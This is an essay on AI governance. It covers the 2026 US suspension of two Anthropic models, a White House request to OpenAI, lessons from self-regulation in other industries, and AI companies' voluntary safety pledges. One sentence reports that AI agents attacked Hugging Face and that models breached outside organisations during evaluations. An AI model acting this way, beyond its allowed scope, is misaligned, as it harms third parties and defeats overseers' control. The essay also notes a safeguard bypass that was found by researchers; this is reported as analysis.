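On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

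The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday, 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) carried. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

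The two sides disagreed about the evidence. Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also reported that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

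An article in War on the Rocks described the episode as showing a system in which "private, unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes". A report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, did prompt the restriction, and Anthropic's new safeguards and promises helped end it.

The order's legal basis was also open to question. Export control law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent these "is-informed" letters to semiconductor exporters, usually about specific customers in China. The order was unprecedented in its breadth because it applied worldwide and covered foreigners inside the United States.

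Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned Lutnick about the restriction in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), a letter from the office of Representative Sam Liccardo. They understood that the department had relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses. They asked what facts supported it, whether the department had skipped required interagency review and public notice, and whether it had tested competing models against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Anthropic had complied on the first evening, so the department could enforce its reading of the law before answering these questions.

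Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June, the deadline that the four legislators had set for his reply. Approved organisations on a list and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and both models were available again the next day, 19 days after the order. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

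These terms resemble a signed agreement with a penalty. Anthropic made promises about its future conduct, and the government could take its products off the market again if the company broke them. However, no legislature had set the terms, and the same official could decide whether Anthropic had met them and what would happen if it had not.

### The request to OpenAI

The White House pursued a similar aim by asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners at first. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick also wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved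 the model, so he spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June.

OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. CAISI ran further tests. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" to a general release, and the model went on public sale two days later. Altman described the talks with Lutnick and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as a "collaborative back and forth", according to Fortune (2026).

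A White House official rejected the phrase "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone make release decisions. But the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that a programme backed by such a threat is voluntary in name only.

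The timing gives this some support, since OpenAI accepted a restriction it disliked two weeks after a competitor lost its newest products. But the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. A company may also cooperate to win government customers or avoid blame for an attack. Still, OpenAI could hardly have thought that refusing carried no risk.

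### Presidential regulation

The two interventions fit a pattern that legal scholars had already criticised. *Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) examines how presidents use their powers over foreign affairs, national security and emergencies to regulate the American economy. Courts give presidents unusual deference in these areas, and the line between foreign and domestic matters is blurred, so a president can avoid the judicial scrutiny that an ordinary regulation would face. Meyer and Sitaraman concluded that this process is less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary administrative law.

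Their article appeared before the events of June 2026, but Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the criticism to those events. Much of it fits. The government did not publish its order to Anthropic, and the public learned its contents from the company and leaks. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. The criteria for lifting the restriction were unclear enough that members of Congress had to ask for them. As for stability, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations with access to Mythos 5 "at any time".

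There is a case for governing this way. Congress had provided no other procedure, and a model that could help an attacker may do harm long before a legislature can debate it. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos 5, and that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to pair any such power with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, lists congressional inaction first among the causes Meyer and Sitaraman give for the growth of presidential regulation.

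Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein described the result as enormous power without a coherent legal framework for using it. Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process, though it had just lost its newest products and so had a commercial reason to prefer predictable rules.

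### The reply from drugs and aircraft

Regulators in other industries have long known less than the companies they supervise. A drug company, for example, knows its product better than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does, so the law makes the company produce the evidence. Since 1962, before selling a new drug, a manufacturer has had to provide evidence that it is safe and substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that it works. The company pays for the trials and the FDA examines the results. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer must show that a new design meets safety standards before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it.

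Placing the burden of proof on the company changes the effect of the first two gaps. A slow regulator then delays the product, and a company that withholds information may not get permission to sell, so it has a reason to disclose what it knows even without a vote on the rules. Bremmer and Suleyman included this burden among their own principles, which is in some tension with their claim that governance requires the companies' participation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a federal agency modeled on the FAA with the power to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

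The comparison is limited because a general-purpose model has no fixed use, whereas a drug trial tests a stated treatment for a stated condition and regulators have decades of practice judging the results. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, so requiring proof of complete safety would keep every model off the market. A developer would instead have to prove that the risk falls below some threshold, which somebody would have to set. The industry doesn't yet agree on how to rate the severity of a bypass, which was the central technical question in June, and Anthropic and several partners have only begun to draft a scale.

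The regulator must also be able to check the proof. Boeing had to prove that the 737 MAX met the FAA's standards, but the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. Boeing did not fully explain a flight-control system that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had concealed crucial information and that the FAA's oversight had failed. An AI agency that borrowed its testers and computing power from developers would risk the same weakness.

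A requirement that applies only at release would also have missed some of the most serious incidents of 2026. During evaluations, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models breached outside organisations. Aviation regulators supervise test flights as well as finished aircraft. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover training, testing and use inside the company.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that pre-approval would let officials punish companies they dislike, and that this danger is greater for a product that can generate speech. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in 2026 makes this a reasonable fear. But the June order showed that officials can already stop a model without such a law. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal could reduce the current risk of retaliation, though a badly drafted one could increase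 it.

### Which gaps are real

The knowledge gap is the best supported of the four. It is more about what happens inside companies than about the general abilities of released models, which outsiders can test. It persists even in Washington, where officials had the power to shut a model down but relied on Amazon and Anthropic to understand the problem. The speed gap is real for comprehensive legislation but much smaller for executive action. Governments are also short of staff and money, although the British institute has achieved a good deal on a budget that is tiny by industry standards.

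The authority gap depends on the country. The United States can stop an American company within a day but lacks a public standard for deciding when to do so. The European Commission has legal powers over models on the EU market. Britain's institute must rely on companies' consent. The evidence therefore supports agreements that give officials access to models, test records and early warnings. It gives much less support to the idea that governments need companies' consent to make any rules.

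## What makes companies keep agreements they sign

An agreement that gives officials access to a company's models and records helps only if the company keeps it. Keeping it can be expensive, because tests delay products and an honest incident report may bring an investigation. Other industries have used signed safety agreements for decades, and researchers have measured how signatories behaved under some of them.

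### The gain from breaking a promise

A simple economic model treats keeping a promise as a calculation. A company keeps its word when:

G < (p × P) + V

G is the gain from breaking the promise, p is the chance that somebody detects the breach, and P is the penalty that follows detection. V is the value of good standing with customers, officials and other signatories, which the company would expect to lose by breaking its word.

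Suppose a company has promised to test each new model for three months before release. In this invented example, skipping the tests would earn it $500 million in early sales, and the penalty for skipping them is $2 billion. If the company doesn't care about its reputation, it will keep the promise only when the chance of detection is above 25%, since a quarter of $2 billion is $500 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty falls to $200 million, and the company's reputation would have to be worth more than $300 million to make up the difference.

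If the penalty is zero, the expected damage to the company's reputation must by itself outweigh the whole $500 million. A breach damages a company's reputation only if outsiders discover it. Exposure would have to cost the company more than $2 billion in lost customers and goodwill if outsiders discover one breach in four, and more than $5 billion if they discover one in ten. AI companies' voluntary pledges to governments carry no penalty of their own, so they depend heavily on reputation.

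The gain from breaking a promise can also grow when rivals break it. A company that skips the tests gets a head start if every other company waits three months, but once the others stop waiting, a company that still tests loses customers to all of them. If that raised the gain from skipping to $900 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 45% for the company to keep its promise. Good standing may also lose value, because customers and officials find it hard to single out one offender among many. But the gain from skipping can instead shrink if cautious customers move to the one company that kept its word.

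Reputation does little to make companies keep an agreement when the whole industry shares that reputation. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each member has a reason to let the others do the expensive work (free riding). Companies with poor records may also join an agreement to hide among better ones (adverse selection), and members may do less than they promised because nobody can see what they do (moral hazard).

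Some scholars think this model is too pessimistic. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) summarises their argument that, even without formal penalties, executives may shame a laggard at a closed meeting, members may come to accept new standards as normal, and companies may copy cheaper and safer methods from one another. The model also leaves out breaches that nobody chose, such as those caused by neglect or lack of money.

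### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. An engineer had declared it unsafe the day before, but factory managers told employees to return or risk losing their jobs (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, 2018, *Five Years After Rana Plaza*). Western clothing brands already had voluntary codes of conduct and sent auditors to check suppliers. Auditors had visited two of the building's factories shortly before the disaster (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017, *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*).

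The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh followed within weeks. More than 40 clothing companies signed it that May, along with two global union federations and four Bangladeshi ones, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013). The brands agreed to independent inspections of their supplier factories. They had to make those factories carry out repairs, ensure the factories could afford them, and stop buying from any that refused. If a brand failed to meet these obligations, the unions could take it to arbitration under Article 5.

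The Accord therefore used different penalties for factories and brands. A factory that ignored the inspectors could lose many of its largest customers at once, which might force an exporter to close. Unions could bring legal claims against brands that ignored hazards at their suppliers, and had their own reasons to do so.

By 2018, inspectors had found 131,953 fire, electrical and structural hazards in the Accord's 1,621 factories and verified repairs to 97,235 of them, or about 74%, according to *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018). Anner attributes these repairs to the Accord's legal force, the unions' share in running it and the duty to drop unsafe suppliers. The RMG Sustainability Council (2026), which took over the Accord's work in Bangladesh in June 2020, reported that 81% of 156,325 hazards in 1,773 factories had verified repairs by 30 June 2026. The two percentages do not show a trend, because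 the International Accord, the successor agreement, changed its calculation method this year and more than 60,000 of the hazards in the latest count were found after the initial inspections.

A high repair rate can hide serious dangers, because a missing sign and a weak pillar each count as one hazard. In an update that Barrett and colleagues quote, the Accord's staff admitted that life-threatening problems remained in too many factories nearly five years after the collapse.

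The unions used the arbitration clause twice, in July and October 2016, to bring claims against two global brands, arguing that the brands had not made suppliers fix hazards on time. The tribunal decided in September 2017 that it could hear both cases. One brand settled that December and the other in January 2018, before a hearing on the merits, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). The brands paid more than $2.3 million towards repairs, according to *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) by IndustriALL, one of the two unions that brought the claims.

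The settlements show that the clause could make a reluctant brand pay, but the amounts were small for a global fashion company and the process took more than a year. The tribunal kept the brands' names confidential, so customers could not punish them. It never ruled on what the Accord required of a brand, which left the next dispute without a precedent.

### The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety

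Walmart, Gap and other North American companies declined to join the Accord. In the same year they set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which they controlled themselves, without unions. Labour groups called it a diluted version of the Accord, but The Regulatory Review's *Will Dueling Standards Improve Worker Safety in Bangladesh?* (2013) found some of its targets more ambitious than the Accord's, including inspection of every factory within a year. The law professor Bjoern Fasterling wrote in *Bangladesh Accord laws that lack bite* that Alliance members also took on binding duties to fund the organisation and further its aims. These duties came from the Alliance's own bylaws and members' agreement, neither of which any union had signed.

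The Alliance, the weaker agreement, did not clearly do worse than the Accord on repairs. In April 2016 it reported that only 24 of its nearly 700 factories had finished all their repairs, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune (2016). When it closed in 2018, it handed over about 600 factories with 90% of their repair plans complete, according to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*. Full completion was also rare under the Accord. By late 2017, 120 of its more than 1,600 factories had fixed every problem found in their initial inspections, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. The two repair rates are not strictly comparable, because the Alliance had fewer factories and published its own results, which labour campaigners disputed. Still, they give little support to the idea that arbitration alone explains the Accord's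 record.

Both agreements made brands stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. The Bangladeshi government supervised exporters outside both agreements, and their slower repairs suggest that this pressure from buyers mattered. In 659 of these factories, repairs were on average only 54% complete a decade after the collapse, according to a Dhaka think tank's study described in The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster*. These factories may have been poorer to begin with, which could explain some of the gap.

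Donaghey and Reinecke conclude that an initiative run by companies can solve problems well in the short run, but only one that involves workers builds the capacity to govern in the long run. Later events fit this view. The Alliance ended after five years, while the Accord's inspections continue under its successors. Neither agreement reached the subcontractors that took on work from larger factories. Barrett and colleagues estimate there may have been as many as 3,000 of these subcontractors, often unknown to the brands whose clothes they made.

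### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry relied much more on reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Several well-publicised events that decade hurt its reputation, above all a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

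As King and Lenox describe it, the programme had ten principles and six codes, which specified more than 100 management practices but no required results. A member had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for instance, but chose its own target. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

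King and Lenox could test the results because American factories must report their toxic emissions to a public register. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry.

Companies whose plants were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. Members did not reduce their emissions faster than other companies. In some statistical models members improved more slowly, but the difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could truthfully report great progress by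 its members even if the programme had no effect.

In an early version of their study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger objected that few companies had joined or left the programme during those years, which made it hard to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but didn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

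The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method also showed a reduction, but less than a quarter as large. The model may explain the contrast. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and attracts attention at once, so the company gains little by neglecting safety. Steady pollution mostly harms other people, and a company saves money by allowing it.

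Critics of Responsible Care had long asked for outside checks, and the association announced them in 2002. From 2005 every member had to hire an accredited auditor. According to a federal report cited in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from King's employer, the Tuck School of Business, his research with Lenox had a direct role in improving the programme.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. Across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, they found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, likewise found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.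 These results don't prove that certification had no effect, especially on rare events such as accidents.

The auditors' criteria may explain the result. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, not that its emissions had fallen to a given level, so a company could pass with modest goals. A field experiment in India has shown that who pays an auditor can also matter.

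The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) still claims progress, with a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without a comparison with companies outside the programme, that figure doesn't show whether the programme caused the fall, and the same is true of the industry-wide decline in the 1990s.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

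American nuclear operators built a much stronger system without signing a treaty or waiting for a statute. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The standard account of its success is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the risk that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all the operators.

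INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators, and gives the plant a numerical grade. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists the grades, pressure from other companies and insurance rates among the reasons it works. INPO's reports are confidential, which makes it easier for operators to admit mistakes but prevents the public from checking its judgment. In a presentation for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Wallace says INPO can go to the operator's board if a plant doesn't improve, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of executives. Wallace adds that some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority.

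INPO also has the backing of a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses every reactor and can close one. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A plant manager who ignores a private warning from INPO therefore risks a public order from the NRC.

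Insurance also gives nuclear operators a reason to follow INPO's standards. Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers use those standards to help decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Jack Devanney, a blogger and sharp critic of the NRC, says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also argues that American liability law makes operators insure each other, so each has a direct financial interest in the others' safety.

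Keeping INPO's standards can also pay for itself. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told him that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. In the model's terms, a company gains little from violating the standards and may end up worse off.

INPO's contribution to nuclear safety is hard to measure. Camacho writes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO was created, but the NRC also supervised the plants. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when almost every company in an industry joins a programme at about the same time, researchers have no similar group of non-members to compare with the members. The chemical industry's programme was easier to test because only some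 companies joined.

Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Many of the others have no operating plant, and several told him they might join later. These newcomers have less to lose from damage to the industry's reputation than a utility that already runs reactors, and they have not yet seen the savings that INPO's members report.

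The public regulator may also become weaker because the private one has worked well. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend plans for fewer government inspections. If the NRC inspected less, it would be less able to act on a warning from INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body should add to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

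### The Christchurch Call

The Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content Online is a prominent agreement that governments and technology companies signed together. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours. That May, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Call. Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight technology companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Amazon, supported it at the start.

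The companies promised to enforce their own rules against such material, reduce the risks of live-streaming and report publicly on their work. Governments promised to enforce their laws and protect free expression. Civil society groups can advise and criticise the supporters, but the Call has no inspectors, arbitration or fines. A company that breaks its promises risks bad publicity and, perhaps, a harsher law.

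A May 2022 attack in Buffalo, New York, gave a rough indication of progress. The Christchurch broadcast had run for 17 minutes, and no user reported it to Facebook until it had ended. In Buffalo, the streaming service Twitch, which Amazon owns, stopped the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots. But viewers had already made copies, and one copy on a smaller site drew more than three million views. New York's Attorney General investigated the platforms' response, judged that even two minutes was too long and recommended legal limits on live-streaming.

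Two attacks on different platforms cannot show what the Call achieved. Companies had other reasons to act faster, including advertisers' complaints and better detection software. From June 2022, a European Union law also required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order or face fines. The Call may have helped by bringing officials and engineers together before the next emergency, but a company could do that work well and still neglect more demanding promises.

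### Penalties, monitoring and self-interest

Across these industries, companies complied most when breaking their promises could lose them business and they could not prevent the loss by themselves. Bangladeshi factories could lose their buyers, and nuclear operators could lose their licences or affordable insurance. Members of Responsible Care faced expulsion only in theory. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", meaning people independent enough to punish a member and knowledgeable enough to know when to do so. The NRC and the unions in Bangladesh fit that description. Industry-funded regulators that work under a public agency, such as FINRA, are another attempt to provide such outsiders.

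Monitoring helped most when inspectors examined what the company had promised to change. An engineer in Dhaka could check whether a factory had replaced a locked gate with a fire door. Responsible Care's certifiers examined management systems instead, and researchers found no measurable change in emissions. An AI company could pass an audit of its safety procedures while its models became more dangerous, unless the auditor also tested the models.

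Self-interest partly took the place of penalties in getting companies to keep their agreements. Operators that followed INPO's standards kept their reactors running longer, and chemical companies seem to have prevented accidents more readily than pollution. Signed promises are therefore likely to work best where safety also makes a product more reliable. They are less likely to work where a company would have to delay a profitable product to protect people who are not its customers.

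Four cases can support these conclusions only as hypotheses. The cases were not randomly sampled but are well-known examples, so they may exaggerate the contrast between success and failure. Strong monitoring, outside penalties and public pressure often appeared together, so the cases cannot show how much each contributed. Their results also have no common scale, since they include repaired fire doors, tonnes of toxic emissions and deleted videos. The strongest evidence, from Responsible Care, supports the narrow conclusion that an industry can sign up its largest companies, write detailed codes and later hire auditors without measurably reducing pollution.

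Even that finding depended on a public register that covered both members and non-members. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI has no comparable register of dangerous behaviour during training or testing, and most records of such behaviour belong to the companies that would sign the agreements.

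## Voluntary pledges by AI companies to governments

Voluntary pledges rely on reputation, so their wording must be precise enough for outsiders to recognise a breach, and outsiders must be able to check the company's conduct. A pledge must also last when a competitor moves ahead, because that is when it is hardest to keep. Since 2023, AI companies have made three prominent pledges to governments: a set of commitments to the Biden White House, another at a summit in Seoul, and an accord with President Trump.

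### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In short, the companies promised to:

1. test models for dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, using both their own staff and outsiders;
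2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model;
4. reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
7. research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
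8. help to address major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. In September the White House extended the promises to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so they applied sooner to companies behind the leaders. The promises were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. They remained in place after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

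Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed how well all 16 signatories had kept their eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They accepted only evidence published by the companies themselves and available by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the full team settled their disagreements.

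The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits its other figures.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators for this promise.

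Companies kept their other promises just as unevenly. Every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to their models. The highest average score, 92%, was for identifying AI-generated audio and images, but companies without models that generate audio or images received full marks. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%.

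### What the scores measure

A zero in this study means the researchers found too little public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the sixth promise committed companies to publish anything. A company could guard its model weights well, keep its methods private for sound security reasons, and still score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but consider public evidence a fair standard for a promise made in public. They also point out that every security indicator was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. The 17% average is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not check the security promise, but weak evidence that the companies had left their models unprotected.

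The scoring could also be generous, because Wang and colleagues credited companies for steps that their other conduct contradicted. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the combinations, and a main reason for their disagreement was that the commitments were vague. For instance, companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams and to work on "advancing privacy", but the text doesn't explain how much would be enough. If two researchers who studied a promise closely can disagree on whether a company kept it, a journalist or customer will struggle to prove a breach.

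The study also cannot show that the pledge caused any of the companies' conduct, because it measured them only once, after they had signed, and had no comparison group of non-signatories. OpenAI, for example, had already had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the pledge. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against about 45% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the promises.

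According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier check by MIT Technology Review relied on the companies' own answers, with six of the first seven signatories replying a year after signing. The magazine found progress on testing and on marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and on public reporting. The White House had created no mechanism to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report publicly, six months after signing, on what they did about each promise and whether they changed anything because of it.

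### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to that recommendation because they required each company to publish a document by a fixed date. The signatories came from more countries than those who signed in Washington. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and other American companies, as well as Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China.

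Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable unless the company reduced them. For example, a company might set a threshold at the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. It would then explain how it would test for that ability, what safeguards it would add and what it would do if they proved inadequate. According to the text published by the British government, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

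This was a much stronger promise than any made in 2023, but each company set its own thresholds and judged whether a model had reached them. A company could keep the promise by setting thresholds too high for any model to reach soon.

Most signatories met the publication deadline or came close. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies that March. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, Nvidia and the start-up Magic, had joined later. xAI had published only a draft and promised a final version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that the company had missed that date, and it published the final version in August. The deadline made these failures easy to identify, whereas Wang and colleagues had to infer from a lack of disclosure whether a company had kept its 2023 promises.

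Compliance with the rest of the text was harder to judge. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had released the model that March and published a safety document about three weeks later, which the parliamentarians considered too late and not detailed enough. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The signatories had promised transparency, but the text did not require a report on each model by its release date, so both sides could cite it.

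The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The highest overall grade in the December edition was also a C+. The grades suggest that publishing a framework did not satisfy informed critics. They do not show how many companies broke the commitments they made in Seoul, because some of the institute's standards go beyond those commitments.

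### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a similar promise before Seoul. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. The company dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

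Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one might lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

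Critics replied that the new policy releases Anthropic from its promise to pause when competitors are close, which is when the promise matters most. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR welcomed the plans for more public reporting but worried about losing fixed thresholds. Without them, he told TIME, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

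Anthropic's reasoning may be correct, but it weakens the case for voluntary pledges. A company gains more from breaking a promise when its rivals have not made the same one, and Anthropic openly cited competition as a reason for changing its policy. It abandoned its promise to pause after 29 months, without having announced a pause under it. The new reports may make the company easier to check, since outsiders could compare them with its conduct, but they would not make it pause.

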